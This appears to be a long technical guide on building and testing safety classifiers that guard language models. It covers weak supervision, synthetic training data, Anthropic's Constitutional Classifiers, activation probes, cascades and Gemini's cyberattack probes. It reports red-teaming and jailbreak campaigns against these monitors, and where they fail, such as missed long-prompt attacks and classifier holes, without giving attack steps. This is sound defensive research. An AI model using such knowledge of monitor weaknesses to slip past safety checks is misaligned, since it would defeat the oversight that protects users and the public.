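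A new format can also make the task easier. Kang and colleagues compared how guards handled single requests and whole conversations about cybersecurity. After they excluded the guards that did very badly, 13 of the remaining 14 had a higher F1 on conversations, perhaps because the assistant's replies made the user's aim clearer. A team using guards therefore has to measure the effect of each format. It also has to test different prompt lengths and kinds of lie, because probes trained on short prompts can fail on long ones, and a detector trained on one kind of lie may miss another.

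### What a formal proof about a guard covers

An ordinary test covers only the texts in it, but Kezins and colleagues tried to prove a property of every input in a region. They trained three toxic-text classifiers from the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B. Each classifier turns a text into a long list of numbers, then scores the list with a weighted sum, much as an activation probe does, and the proof covers only the scoring step.

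The researchers ran 10,000 known toxic texts through each classifier and treated each list of numbers as a point in space. They then drew a box around the points, rotated to fit them closely. A larger weighted sum always gives a higher score, so the lowest score in the box must be at one of its corners. Code can calculate the weighted sum there directly:

*z*min = Σ min(*w*ᵢ*l*ᵢ, *w*ᵢ*u*ᵢ) + *b*

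For each number *i*, *w*ᵢ is its weight, *l*ᵢ and *u*ᵢ are the lower and upper sides of the box, and *b* is a constant. If even this corner scores above the threshold, the classifier flags every point in the box. Otherwise the box has a *hole*, meaning at least one point that the classifier treats as safe.

For all three classifiers, every box contained at least one point that the classifier missed. This held whether the researchers drew one large box or several smaller ones around clusters of points, and at both thresholds they tried.

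A hole doesn't have to correspond to any text. Suppose a classifier uses only two numbers, with weights 2 and −1 and a constant of 1, and flags any total above zero. Four toxic texts give the points (1, 2), (3, 2), (2, 0) and (2, 4), whose totals are 1, 5, 5 and 1, so the classifier flags all four. The box around them runs from 1 to 3 in the first number and from 0 to 4 in the second. The corner with the lowest total is (1, 4), at −1, so the box has a hole there, but perhaps no text would produce that point.

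Kezins and colleagues could not turn the holes they found back into text, but they did find real failures by checking the toxic texts used to draw the boxes. Some of these texts scored between 0.002 and 0.070, far below thresholds of 0.37 to 0.80. Anyone could have found these misses by running the classifier on the texts. The single large box contains every text used to draw it, so the misses guarantee that it has a hole. For that box, the failed proof adds no information about real text beyond the list of missed texts.

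Even a successful proof would not have covered most new toxic texts for the Llama classifier, because its single box contained only 23% of them. The box for GPT-2 also contained many acceptable texts, for which a low score would be correct.

The researchers also fitted bell-shaped distributions to the toxic points and calculated how much of each distribution the classifier would flag: 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. On 100 real toxic texts, the classifiers flagged 85, 100 and 86, respectively. Because the calculated percentages describe a model of the data, they can't replace a measured miss rate. Lowering BERT's threshold from 0.48 to 0.13 raised its calculated figure to 100%, but also raised false blocks from 6 to 59 on 100 acceptable texts.

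The Llama result shows how a small test can mislead. The classifier caught all 100 toxic texts in the test, yet gave very low scores to some of the 10,000 used to build the boxes. A perfect result on 100 texts is compatible with a miss rate of almost 4%, which would mean nearly 400 misses in 10,000.

### What "generalises" can mean

A developer who says a guard "generalises" should name the change in inputs that the test covered. For each test, the table gives the strongest claim that a good result can support.

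| Test | What a good result supports | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Random rows | The check works on more items like the labelled ones | New classes, languages and formats |
| Whole class held out | The check can recognise a kind of violation without training examples of it | Whether the next new class will be as easy |
| Whole language held out | The check works in that language, as the test's writers used it | Other languages and dialects |
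| Later months held out | The check coped with the changes in that period | Later changes in products or users |
| New interface | The check works in that format | Other formats, tools and policies |
| Hard negatives | The check can separate violations from similar acceptable items | The false-block rate on everyday traffic, where close cases are rarer |
| Proof about a region of internal points | The classifier flags every point in the region | Whether new violations will fall inside it |

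A claim in this form might read: "The check was trained on data up to June. On 200 requests from July and August for other customers' data, it missed 9% (95% interval 6–14%). It blocked 2% (1–4%) of 500 similar but acceptable requests." A buyer can compare those figures with another product's results on the same items, and can see that the claim reports no tests in Polish.

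## Turning rules and a written policy into a trained classifier

If testing shows that a team's rules miss too many violations, the team can train a classifier for the part of the policy that needs judgement and leave exact conditions, such as a spending cap, in code. The old rules are still useful, both as a record of what the company has tried to stop and as a cheap way to label training data. The work has seven steps:

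1. Rewrite the rule file as a policy that lists forbidden and permitted cases.
2. Collect logged decisions and appeals, plus a sample of what the rules let through.
3. Have two people label the sample separately, measure how far they agree, and fix the policy where they don't.
4. Use the old rules to label more of the logs, as extra training data with known flaws.
5. Generate synthetic violations and hard negatives for cases with few real examples.
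6. Fine-tune a small model on the result.
7. Test it on held-out classes and on items that no rule recognises.

### From patterns to a policy

Suppose a shop's assistant must not give one customer's data to another. Its rule file has a pattern that blocks any message containing a name with "'s" and the word "address", and an exception for messages that contain "gift". Neither line explains its purpose. An engineer who asks around might learn that the assistant once gave out a stranger's address, and that buyers later complained when they couldn't check on presents. The team can write both concerns down as cases:

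| Forbidden | Permitted |
|---|---|
| Asking for another customer's address, phone number or orders | Asking for one's own |
| Asking the assistant to confirm a guess about where a customer lives | Asking whether a present reached the person the user sent it to |
| Asking who bought a particular item | Asking how many people bought it |

Each permitted case resembles the forbidden case beside it. Labellers need such pairs to find the boundary, and the team can reuse them when generating hard negatives.

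### Labels from logs and appeals

The logs record which messages the rules blocked, but the team can't treat every block as a correct label because the rule may have been wrong. Appeals correct some of these errors. When a reviewer agrees that a customer's blocked message was acceptable, the team gains a hard negative from real traffic. Appeals rarely reveal violations that the rules missed, though, since a person who has obtained someone else's address has no reason to complain.

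The team therefore has to label some of the messages that the rules allowed. If one message in 1,000 breaks the policy, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about one violation. Labeling messages that a prompted judge flags first will turn up more violations for the same effort. The team should also keep a random sample, or record how heavily it sampled each group, so that it can estimate error rates on ordinary traffic.

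Two people then label the same messages without consulting each other. Suppose they label 500. Both mark 40 as violations and 430 as acceptable, and they disagree about 30, with each person calling 15 of those violations. They agree on 94% of the messages, but most messages are acceptable, so even two people labelling at random would often agree. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

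Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement, 0.94, and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Each person marked 55 of the 500 messages (11%) as violations, so *p*ₑ = 0.11² + 0.89² ≈ 0.80 and κ ≈ 0.69, where 1 would be perfect. The raw counts are more worrying, because both people marked only 40 of the 70 messages that at least one of them marked.

Reading the 30 disputed messages may explain why. For example, 18 of them might ask for a parcel's tracking number, which one labeller treats as the recipient's data and the other as the sender's. The policy's owner has to decide whose data it is, add the case to the table and have someone relabel the affected messages, because a third labeller's casting vote would only hide the problem.

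### Three rules that vote or abstain

A few hundred labelled messages are enough for a useful test but may be too few for training. *Weak supervision* adds labels from sources that are easy to use but often wrong, such as rules. *Data Programming* (Ratner, De Sa and colleagues, 2016) describes a general method, and *Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017) presents software for it. A programmer turns each rule into a *labelling function*, which either votes for a label or abstains. A blocking rule normally lets a message through when it finds no match. As a labelling function, it abstains instead, so the lack of a match doesn't count as a vote for "acceptable".

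This invented example uses three rules for the shop. Their accuracies come from a sample with equal numbers of violations and acceptable messages.

- **Name** votes "violation" if a message contains a name with "'s" and the word "order", "address" or "phone". Its votes are right 80% of the time.
- **Pronoun** votes "violation" if "her", "his" or "their" comes before one of those words. Its votes are right 75% of the time.
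- **Own** votes "acceptable" if a message contains "my order" or "my account". Its votes are right 90% of the time.

In the simplest model in *Data Programming*, the rules make independent errors, abstentions carry no information, and half of all items are violations. The votes then combine as

odds of a violation = Π ( *a*ᵢ / (1 − *a*ᵢ) )^*v*ᵢ

where *a*ᵢ is the accuracy of rule *i*, and *v*ᵢ is 1 for a "violation" vote, −1 for "acceptable" and 0 for an abstention. A vote from Name multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2 = 4, a vote from Pronoun multiplies them by 3, and a vote from Own divides them by 9.

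| Message | Name | Pronoun | Own | Odds | Probability of a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What address is on Dana's order? | Violation | – | – | 4 | 0.80 |
| Read me Dana's phone number, I've lost her address. | Violation | Violation | – | 12 | 0.92 |
| What address is on my order? | – | – | Acceptable | 1/9 | 0.10 |
| Did Dana's present go out with my order? | Violation | – | Acceptable | 4/9 | 0.31 |
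| Where does the man who bought the last blue lamp live? | – | – | – | – | No label |

A simple majority vote would tie on the fourth message, but the weighted vote correctly favours "acceptable" because Own is the more reliable rule. The last message is a violation that none of the three rules can detect.

The classifier trains on these probabilities instead of firm labels. For a message with probability *p*, training adjusts the classifier's score *s* to reduce

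loss = −*p* log *s* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *s*)

which is smallest when *s* = *p*. A doubtful label therefore pulls the score less far towards 0 or 1 than a confident one. The probabilities would be badly wrong on live traffic, where violations are rare. If only one message in 100 is a violation, the odds start at 1 to 99 instead of 1 to 1, and a single vote from Name means a probability of about 4%. The team should therefore choose the threshold on live messages that people have labelled.

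A team without labelled messages can estimate its rules' accuracies from how often the rules agree. If two rules make independent errors and are right with probabilities *a* and *b*, they agree with probability *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). Suppose three such rules always vote and are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. The first and second agree on 74% of items, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%. We can calculate the three accuracies from these agreement rates, provided the rules are right more often than not. Ratner and colleagues' software does something similar for many rules at once.

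The method can fail badly when rules share their errors. In an example from Ratner and colleagues, five of ten rules are in effect copies of one another and are right half the time, while the other five are independent and right 99% of the time. The simple model estimates the copies' accuracy at 100% and the independent rules' accuracy at 50%. Old block lists are prone to this because engineers often write new patterns by editing existing ones. Name and Pronoun also can't disagree, since both vote only for "violation". Snorkel can search for related rules and adjust for them, but a team that has already labelled a sample can measure each rule's accuracy directly.

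### Testing whether the classifier only relearned the rules

If every training label comes from three patterns, a classifier can fit the labels well just by learning those patterns. It would then use more compute than the rules without catching anything they miss.

In *Debiasing Made State-of-the-art*, Dong, Wang and Shang (2023) labelled news articles, forum posts and film reviews by keyword, trained a classifier on those labels, and used its confidence to pick out the labels most likely to be right. This worked poorly because the classifier was confident about any text that contained a keyword. They then built a comparison set with the same rate of wrong labels but placed the errors at random, and the classifier's confidence became a good indicator of which labels were right. The method had therefore failed on the keyword labels because the classifier had learned the rule that produced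 the errors, not because there were too many errors.

Their remedy is to delete the keywords from the training text, so that the classifier has to use the other words. They keep the half of the labels in which this classifier is most confident and train the final model from those. If nobody remembers which keywords produced the labels, deleting words at random also works. When a text has *k* keywords and *n* other informative words, deleting each word with probability *d* removes every keyword and keeps at least one informative word with probability

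*d*^*k* × (1 − *d*^*n*)

With one keyword, 27 other informative words and *d* = 0.88, the result is about 85%. A team should test this before relying on it for a safety policy. In a request for personal data, "her address" may be part of what makes the message a violation, whereas a news article about "football" is still about football without that word.

A classifier trained on labels from rules can correctly classify text that none of the rules label. Ratner and colleagues wrote 33 rules to find sentences reporting that a chemical caused a disease. All 33 abstained on a sentence about a muscle disorder that appeared after a patient received magnesium, but a neural network trained on the rules' labels classified it correctly. One example shows only that this is possible, and the theoretical guarantee in *Data Programming* adds no support, because it assumes that the text contains no further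 information about the label once the rules' votes are known. If that were true of items on which every rule abstains, no classifier could sort them by label.

The team therefore has to test for it, using messages that people have labelled. Some should be violations on which every rule abstains, and others acceptable messages that a rule wrongly flags. In this invented example, two classifiers trained on the same rules get very different results:

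| Test items | Old rules | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 violations on which every rule abstains | Catch 0 | Catches 2 | Catches 26 |
| 40 acceptable messages that a rule flags | Block 40 | Blocks 37 | Blocks 9 |

Classifier A has relearned the rules. Classifier B has learned something closer to the policy, though its true catch rate could be anywhere from about 50% to 78% because it was measured on only 40 violations. An ordinary test set could hide the difference, because both might do well on messages that the rules already handle correctly. *Weaker Than You Think* (Zhu, Shen and colleagues, 2023) found that further training on correctly labelled examples that contradict the rules reduces bias towards the rules, which suggests a partial fix for classifier A.

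Rules also complicate the held-out-class test. To hold out requests for customers' data, the team must remove both the labelled examples of that class and every labelling function that votes on it, or the rules will put the class back into the training data.

### How many labelled examples a team needs

Zhu and colleagues argue that people can usually get a classifier as good as one from weak supervision by labelling a few hundred messages, in which case weak supervision may not save any work. They tested five weak-supervision methods on eight English datasets, covering tasks such as sorting news by topic and film reviews by sentiment. Without correctly labelled examples for choosing training settings, the resulting models did about as well as the rules or worse. When such examples were available, training directly on them usually worked better than using them to choose settings. Training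 on ten examples per class was enough to beat one of the strongest weak-supervision methods on three of the four text classification datasets.

In *Stronger Than You Think*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) reply that most of those datasets were too easy. They confirm that fewer than 200 correct labels are enough to match weak supervision on four of six older datasets. But it took more than 1,000 on Banking77, a set of bank customers' questions in 77 categories with 209 keyword rules, and on Amazon31, a set of product reviews in 31 categories. For Claude9, a dataset of unfair terms in online contracts, a law graduate student wrote the rules. A model trained on the rules' labels and then on 200 correct ones was still about 5% ahead of a model trained on the correct labels alone.

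A shop's safety check has only two labels, like the easy datasets. But its violations are rare and its policy is unusual, as in Claude9, where more than 90% of the sentences belong to one class. The disagreement therefore doesn't settle whether the shop's rules are worth using as labellers. Zhu and colleagues also found that elaborate methods barely beat training on the rules' labels first and the correct labels second, which suggests using that order. The shop can train one model this way and another on the correct labels alone, and discard the rules' labels if the second model performs just as well.

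For a familiar kind of harm, a few hundred examples can go a long way. In a 2024 guide, Google describes a hate-speech classifier made from Gemma, its family of small open models. The recipe uses *LoRA*, which leaves the model's original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. On ETHOS, a dataset of YouTube and Reddit comments, the results were:

| Training examples | F1 on ETHOS | AUROC on ETHOS |
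|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| 800 | 0.84 | 0.88 |

The extra 600 examples improved the ranking of comments much more than they improved F1. Google doesn't report the false-block rate. The result may also be a poor guide for other policies, because a language model's pretraining data includes a lot about hate speech and nothing about a particular shop's refund rules.

Newer guards also have a much broader scope and use far more training data. *YuFeng-XGuard* was trained on 2.8 million samples covering 28 risk categories in many languages. A team with one policy can find out how many labelled examples it needs by training on 100, 200 and 400 of them and plotting the errors on a fixed test set. If the errors are still falling at 400, more labels will probably help. If they have levelled off, the team should look for mistakes in the labels or missing kinds of example.

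### Generating the missing examples

Logs seldom contain every case the policy covers, so the team has to write or generate some examples. Kang and colleagues generated violating requests with language models that had little safety training, then used a second prompt to reverse the intent of each request. For the shop, "Tell me where Dana lives" might become "Tell me which address you have for me." The researchers also presented the examples in several forms, including statements, questions and conversations in which the user's aim gradually becomes clear.

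*YuFeng-XGuard* generated new rules as well as new messages for its training data. A language model took a labelled message and wrote a rule that either changed the label or left it unchanged. For example, a new ban could make a previously acceptable message a violation. The model then judged the message again, given only the new rule, and a second model discarded inconsistent results. Training on these examples should teach a guard to follow the policy in its prompt instead of its default notion of harm.

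The guard handled new bans better than changes to old ones. On the developers' e-commerce test, which adds new rules, it caught 84% of violations, and 99% of its flags were correct. On another of their tests, in which rules widened or narrowed an existing category, it caught 89%, but only 65% of its flags were correct. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard caught 95% on the second test, with 52% of its flags correct. A program that flagged nearly everything would score about the same if half the items were violations. A team whose policy depends on fine distinctions may therefore need to fine-tune even a guard that can read a written policy.

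### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest published example of the whole process. It describes classifiers trained to stop people from using jailbreaks to get Claude, Anthropic's language model, to help with weapons of mass destruction. The main measurements come from a version that covers only chemical weapons.

The policy, or "constitution", consists of two lists. The harmful list covers acquiring, producing and delivering the most tightly controlled chemicals, and evading the controls on their sale. The harmless list is much longer and includes ordinary chemistry, such as cleaning products and school experiments, and everyday requests, such as making a sandwich. Some entries put phrases from the harmful list into innocent settings, as in "Purification of natural gas". The harmless list also includes harmful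 requests unrelated to chemistry, such as creating a phishing scam, because other safeguards are supposed to handle those.

For topics on both lists, a model that had not been trained to refuse wrote requests and answers, and another model filtered out accidental refusals. The researchers then varied the examples by translating and paraphrasing them and by wrapping them in known jailbreaks. They also added harmless text, which they collected from contractors rather than from customers' conversations.

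They used this data to train separate input and output classifiers. The input classifier checks the user's request, including attempts to set up a code that would disguise the answer. The output classifier works while Claude is writing. After each token, it estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful, so the application can stop the answer partway through. Once the application has stopped, a later low score can't restart it, so the researchers wanted training to reflect the highest score so far. Using that maximum from the beginning can make training unstable, and they introduced it gradually:

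score(*t*) = (1 − ω) *s*(*t*) + ω max( *s*(1), …, *s*(*t*) )

Here *s*(*t*) is the classifier's own estimate at token *t*, and ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training.

Both classifiers worked best when the researchers started from a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that had not yet been trained as an assistant. Assistant training had probably already taught the other versions what to treat as harmful. They might, for example, treat any discussion of explosives as a violation, although this policy covers only chemical weapons.

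An early prototype withstood more than 3,000 estimated hours of attacks by people competing for rewards of up to $15,000. Nobody got Claude to answer all ten forbidden questions in enough detail. But the prototype also refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The researchers expanded the harmless list, adjusted the thresholds and trained smaller classifiers, with these results:

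| Measure | Test data | Without classifiers | With classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful jailbreaks | Synthetic attacks based on ten chemical-weapons questions | 86% | Under 5% |
| Refusals on live traffic | 5,000 Claude.ai conversations | Not given | 0.38 percentage points higher |
| Refusals on chemistry questions | 1,000 chemistry conversations from WildChat, a public collection | 3.6% | 7.0% |
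| False blocks on easier chemistry | MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark | – | 1.5% |
| False blocks on advanced chemistry | GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level questions | – | 26% |
| Computing cost | Token counts from 1,000 Claude.ai exchanges | – | 23.7% higher |

The attack result is strong because the test used methods that the researchers had left out of the training data. It may still overstate performance somewhat, since they chose the thresholds using their jailbreak dataset. The increase in refusals is about 19 of the 5,000 conversations, but it is much larger for chemists, as the GPQA result shows. Most of the added computation comes from the input classifier, because the average exchange had about 19,300 tokens of input and only 600 of output. Anthropic's 2026 successor system uses activation probes to reduce this computation.

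The researchers also retrained the classifiers without the synthetic examples from the harmless list, while keeping the pool of ordinary harmless text. Including the examples improved robustness to attack by more than 40%. They help because a classifier that gives harmless chemistry questions high scores needs a higher threshold to avoid false blocks, and a higher threshold lets more attacks through. Removing any one of the list's three parts (harmless chemistry, other harmful requests and everyday requests) also hurt performance. In preliminary tests, the researchers reduced false blocks by adding topics that an earlier classifier had wrongly refused and training again. A shop could do the same with wrongly refused topics it finds through appeals.

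### Signs that the training data is at fault

A classifier trained on one prompted judge's labels can learn the judge's mistakes and still score well against those labels. The team can detect this by comparing both the classifier and the judge with people's labels. Suppose the classifier agrees with the judge on 97% of messages and with people on 88%. The team would then read the messages where the classifier and judge agree with each other but not with people. If most of these concern the same clause of the policy, the judge probably misread that clause.

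*YuFeng-XGuard* used one large language model to label the data and a more capable one to check the labels, but two such models may misread a policy in the same way. Combining different kinds of evidence is safer. *SALUS* (2026), which looks for wrong answers in database benchmarks, groups its labelling functions by the kind of evidence they use. Votes from different groups had an average correlation of only 0.081, and removing any one group lowered the error-detection F1, by up to 0.0436. The shop could similarly combine a text pattern, a judge's verdict and a lookup of whether the named person appears on the user's own orders.

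A high score on a public benchmark may show only that the training labels and the benchmark follow the same policy. *YuFeng-XGuard*'s developers labelled their data according to the risk categories of S-Eval, one of the benchmarks they later tested on. The eight-billion-parameter guard has an F1 of 0.925 on S-Eval's prompts, well above every competing guard in the comparison. On ToxicChat its F1 is 0.711, below the 0.813 that an older guard, Qwen3Guard 8B, reaches in its more lenient setting.

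Synthetic training data can also teach a classifier to recognise a language model's style instead of violations. This can happen when all the violations come from a language model and all the acceptable messages come from real customers. The classifier will then do very well on synthetic test items but miss a customer who types "whats danas adress". The team can check for this by training a simple classifier to tell synthetic acceptable messages from real ones. If its AUROC is near 1, the main classifier could be relying on style. To fix this, the team can generate violations and acceptable messages in the same way and include real examples of both. Anthropic's harmless list may also have helped because it gave the classifiers synthetic text that was not a violation.

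Poor synthetic examples can also be worse than none. Sharma and colleagues left automatically generated attacks out of their improved classifiers' training data because the supposedly harmless examples that came with them were too close to the harmful topics. They recommend checking that each generated attack gets a harmful answer from an unprotected model, and removing refusals and off-topic answers.

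When labellers interpret the policy differently, the classifier's errors stop falling even as the training set grows. Its scores on one kind of message stay near the middle of the range, and its decisions on those messages may change after a new labeller joins. The team can confirm the cause by having two labellers label the same 50 messages of that kind. If they disagree about 20 of them, the classifier has no consistent answer to learn, and the policy's owner needs to rewrite the relevant clause before anyone retrains the model.

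## Cutting the cost of trained checks: activation probes and cascades

An accurate trained classifier can still cost too much to run on every message. An activation probe reduces this cost by reusing numbers the monitored model has already computed, and a cascade reduces it by sending only a small share of messages to an expensive check. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published detailed tests of both.

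### From activations to a score

A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer produces its own list of activations for every token, often thousands of numbers long. A *linear probe* has one learned weight for each number in the list and gives token *j* the score

*z*ⱼ = *w* · *x*ⱼ + *b*

Suppose a layer had only three activations per token, and training gave the probe the weights 2, −1 and 0.5 and the constant −1. A token with activations 1.5, 0.5 and 2 would score 3 − 0.5 + 1 − 1 = 2.5, which the squeezing function σ turns into 0.92. A token with activations 0, 1 and 1 would score −1.5, or 0.18 after squeezing. Training adjusts only the probe's weights and constant, so the monitored model does not change.

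The application needs one verdict for the whole text, so the probe also needs a rule for combining the token scores. It can average them, take the highest, or keep a running average that gives recent tokens more weight. This choice mattered a great deal in Google DeepMind's tests.

### What a probe costs to run and train

Each weight in a probe requires one multiplication and one addition. In a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer, a probe on every layer needs 2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with a separate model with four billion parameters, which needs roughly eight billion operations per token, about 21,000 times as many. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026), which tests probes that detect malicious requests, cites an estimate that a language model used as a monitor needs about a million times as much computation as a probe.

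These comparisons count only the added computation. If a team ran a second model just to get its activations, the added computation would include all of that model's computation.

Copying activations out of the model also takes some time and memory. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) measured this on a seven-billion-parameter model. Copying one layer added no measurable delay when the model handled one request at a time, and a 0.067% delay when it handled eight together. The copy took 4 to 41 megabytes, depending on the length of the text. These figures exclude the probe's own arithmetic.

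Storage can be a bigger problem during training. If each activation takes two bytes, storing a 1,000-token exchange takes about 8 megabytes for one layer with 4,096 activations per token, and 377 megabytes for 46 such layers. Kramár and colleagues use a single layer and recommend saving its activations to disk so that a team can try many probe designs quickly. Cunningham and colleagues use every layer and found it better to recompute the activations during training.

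*Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that developers need a separate probe for each model, task and numerical precision. The same model can also produce slightly different activations depending on how many requests the hardware processes together. In the paper's tests of 768 trained probes, these differences were harmless when a probe read the prompt.

### Judging a reply together with its prompt

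The output classifier in Anthropic's 2025 system did not receive the user's input, so it could miss a reply that was harmful only as an answer to a particular request. In its successor, Constitutional Classifiers++, Cunningham and colleagues replaced the input and output classifiers with a single *exchange classifier*. It first classifies the prompt alone, then classifies the reply in batches of tokens as the model writes it, using the prompt as context.

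The exchange classifier took about 50% more compute to run than the older pair because a larger model now had to check the output. The researchers therefore put a smaller exchange classifier in front of it, which checks everything and passes suspicious exchanges to the large one. Many false alarms are acceptable at this first stage because the user notices nothing unless the large classifier also flags the exchange.

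If the first stage costs *c*₁ per exchange, the second costs *c*₂, and the first passes on a share *e* of exchanges, the average cost is

cost = *c*₁ + *e* × *c*₂

In this version, the first stage used about a third as much compute as the second and passed about 10% of traffic on to it. If the second stage uses one unit of compute, the average is 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 units. The first stage accounts for 77% of that, which matches the share Cunningham and colleagues report.

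| First stage's cost | Share passed on | Average cost | Spent in the first stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 10% | 0.43 | 77% |
| 0.33 | 5% | 0.38 | 87% |
| Almost 0 (a probe) | 10% | 0.10 | Almost none |
| Almost 0 (a probe) | 5.5% | 0.055 | Almost none |

Halving the share passed to the second stage would save only 12%, because most of the money is spent on the first stage, which checks everything. Replacing the first stage with a probe saves far more.

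The inputs to this calculation are approximate. An average of 0.43 units of compute implies that the cascade reduced compute by a factor of 2.3. The paper reports a total reduction by a factor of 5.4, and the updated second-stage model alone accounts for a factor of three. That leaves a factor of about 1.8 for the cascade, or an average of 0.56 units.

### Training a probe to judge an unfinished reply

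A probe that monitors a reply must score every token, but the training labels apply to whole exchanges. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same paragraph, and only one goes on to give dangerous instructions. Ordinary training would push the probe's score for that paragraph towards 0.5, even though the paragraph is harmless.

Cunningham and colleagues changed the training in two ways. First, they average the probe's scores over a window of 16 tokens, so that a single odd token can't make an exchange look harmful. Second, they give more weight to the positions where the averaged score *z̄* is high:

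weight at *t* = exp(*z̄*ₜ / τ) / Σₛ exp(*z̄*ₛ / τ)

The sum runs over all positions *s* in the exchange, and τ controls how strongly training concentrates on the highest scores. The researchers set it to 1. Take an invented exchange with averaged scores of −3, −2 and 4 at three positions. The third position gets 99.7% of the weight. The loss at each position is −log σ(*z̄*) if the exchange is harmful and −log(1 − σ(*z̄*)) if it is harmless, and training tries to make the total small:

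| True label of the exchange | Loss with equal weights | Loss with the new weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1.73 | 0.03 |
| Harmless | 1.40 | 4.00 |

The new weights barely penalize the probe for treating the opening of a harmful exchange as harmless, but they penalize a confident false alarm heavily. The heavy penalty makes sense because one false alarm would cut off the rest of the reply. In live use, a running average replaces the 16-token window, so the system has to store only one number between tokens.

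Each change improved the probe, and the two together worked best. Probes did worse with windows much shorter or longer than 16 tokens, or with fewer layers. The researchers trained on only about a quarter of their exchange data because more examples didn't improve the probe further.

They tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to get dangerous answers. None of these people's attempts had been used in training. With each check's threshold set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations from WildChat, about 1.4% of attacks got past the probe. It did better than the small first-stage classifier and almost as well as the larger one, a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5, but it raised more false alarms on harmless scientific requests.

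The probe and the larger classifier also made different mistakes. Their scores on the attacks agreed less closely than those of the two text classifiers, and combining the probe with the larger classifier worked better than combining the two text classifiers. The final system therefore uses the probe twice. It first decides whether to pass an exchange on, and its score then counts towards the final verdict:

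*z*final = 0.55 × *z*probe + 0.45 × *z*classifier

If the probe scores an exchange 2 and the classifier scores it −3, the weighted sum is 1.10 − 1.35 = −0.25, which the sigmoid function converts to 0.44. This is below a threshold of 0.5, so the reply would continue.

### What Anthropic's tests support

The researchers ran the final system on live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 as a shadow deployment, so its verdicts had no effect on users. The probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier. The system flagged 0.05% of all exchanges, which would have ended in refusals.

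Anthropic also paid people to search for attacks on each of the four systems. A *high-risk vulnerability* in the table is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Computing cost (older pair = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Share of live traffic flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design: separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
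| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two exchange classifiers in a cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The paper's headline 40-fold reduction in compute compares the final system with Anthropic's own exchange classifier, which uses the most compute of the four. The final system uses about 29 times less compute than the older pair. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, estimates that the final system would add roughly 1% to the compute used for Claude Opus 4.0 traffic.

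The summary also misdescribes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries. The paper defines it as the share of all queries flagged, harmful or not, so false blocks make up at most 0.05% of traffic. The summary calls this an 87% drop from the 2025 system's 0.38%, but when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design, it flagged 0.073% of live traffic, so the like-for-like drop is about a third. The two intermediate systems flagged slightly less than the final one. Because nobody labelled the traffic that passed, the live test doesn't measure how many harmful queries got through.

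To look for attacks the system missed, paid testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours, and no *universal jailbreak*, a single attack that works on all eight questions at half the detail of an unprotected model. This isn't enough evidence to rank the system above the others. At the older design's rate, testers would have found only three or four vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, so the lower count could be partly luck.

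The case for judging replies together with prompts is stronger, because all three newer systems do it. Testers found eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts on these systems. At the older rate, they would have found about 19. Even this comparison isn't strict, because Anthropic raised the top reward and replaced four of the eight questions between campaigns.

Cunningham and colleagues report that expert testers outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the cascade without probes, though this took substantial effort and automated tools. Faults in the surrounding software also created vulnerabilities unrelated to the classifiers' accuracy, so the researchers recommend testing the complete system. They also recommend regular testing by people, because a team that relies only on synthetic tests may tune its classifiers to a narrow set of cases.

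### Long prompts and the Gemini probes

Kramár and colleagues built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probes read one layer from the middle of the model and check only the user's input. Their training set had 3,175 examples, none of them long, because training on long prompts takes far more computing power and infrastructure. The probes therefore had to work on long prompts without having trained on any.

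They tested each probe on nine kinds of input. Four were acceptable: ordinary short prompts, ordinary prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens, and harmless cybersecurity questions in single messages and in conversations. The other five were attacks: short ones, long ones, conversations that gradually turned harmful, and two sets of jailbreaks. The training, validation and test sets shared no prompts, and they deliberately chose test inputs that differed in kind from those in the other two sets.

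The researchers trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the version that did best on the validation set. They then chose the threshold that minimised a weighted error on the same set. A false block on ordinary traffic counted 50, a miss counted 5, and a false block on a harmless cybersecurity question counted 2. A team that worries more about misses would give them a higher weight, and might then prefer a different probe.

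| Check | Long attacks missed | Long ordinary prompts blocked | Short attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaging all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 3.53% |
| MultiMax probe | 0.4% | 7.8% | 15.3% | 5.35% |
| Rolling attention probe (the one selected) | 3.0% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 9.4% | 2.38% |
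| Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 2.04% |

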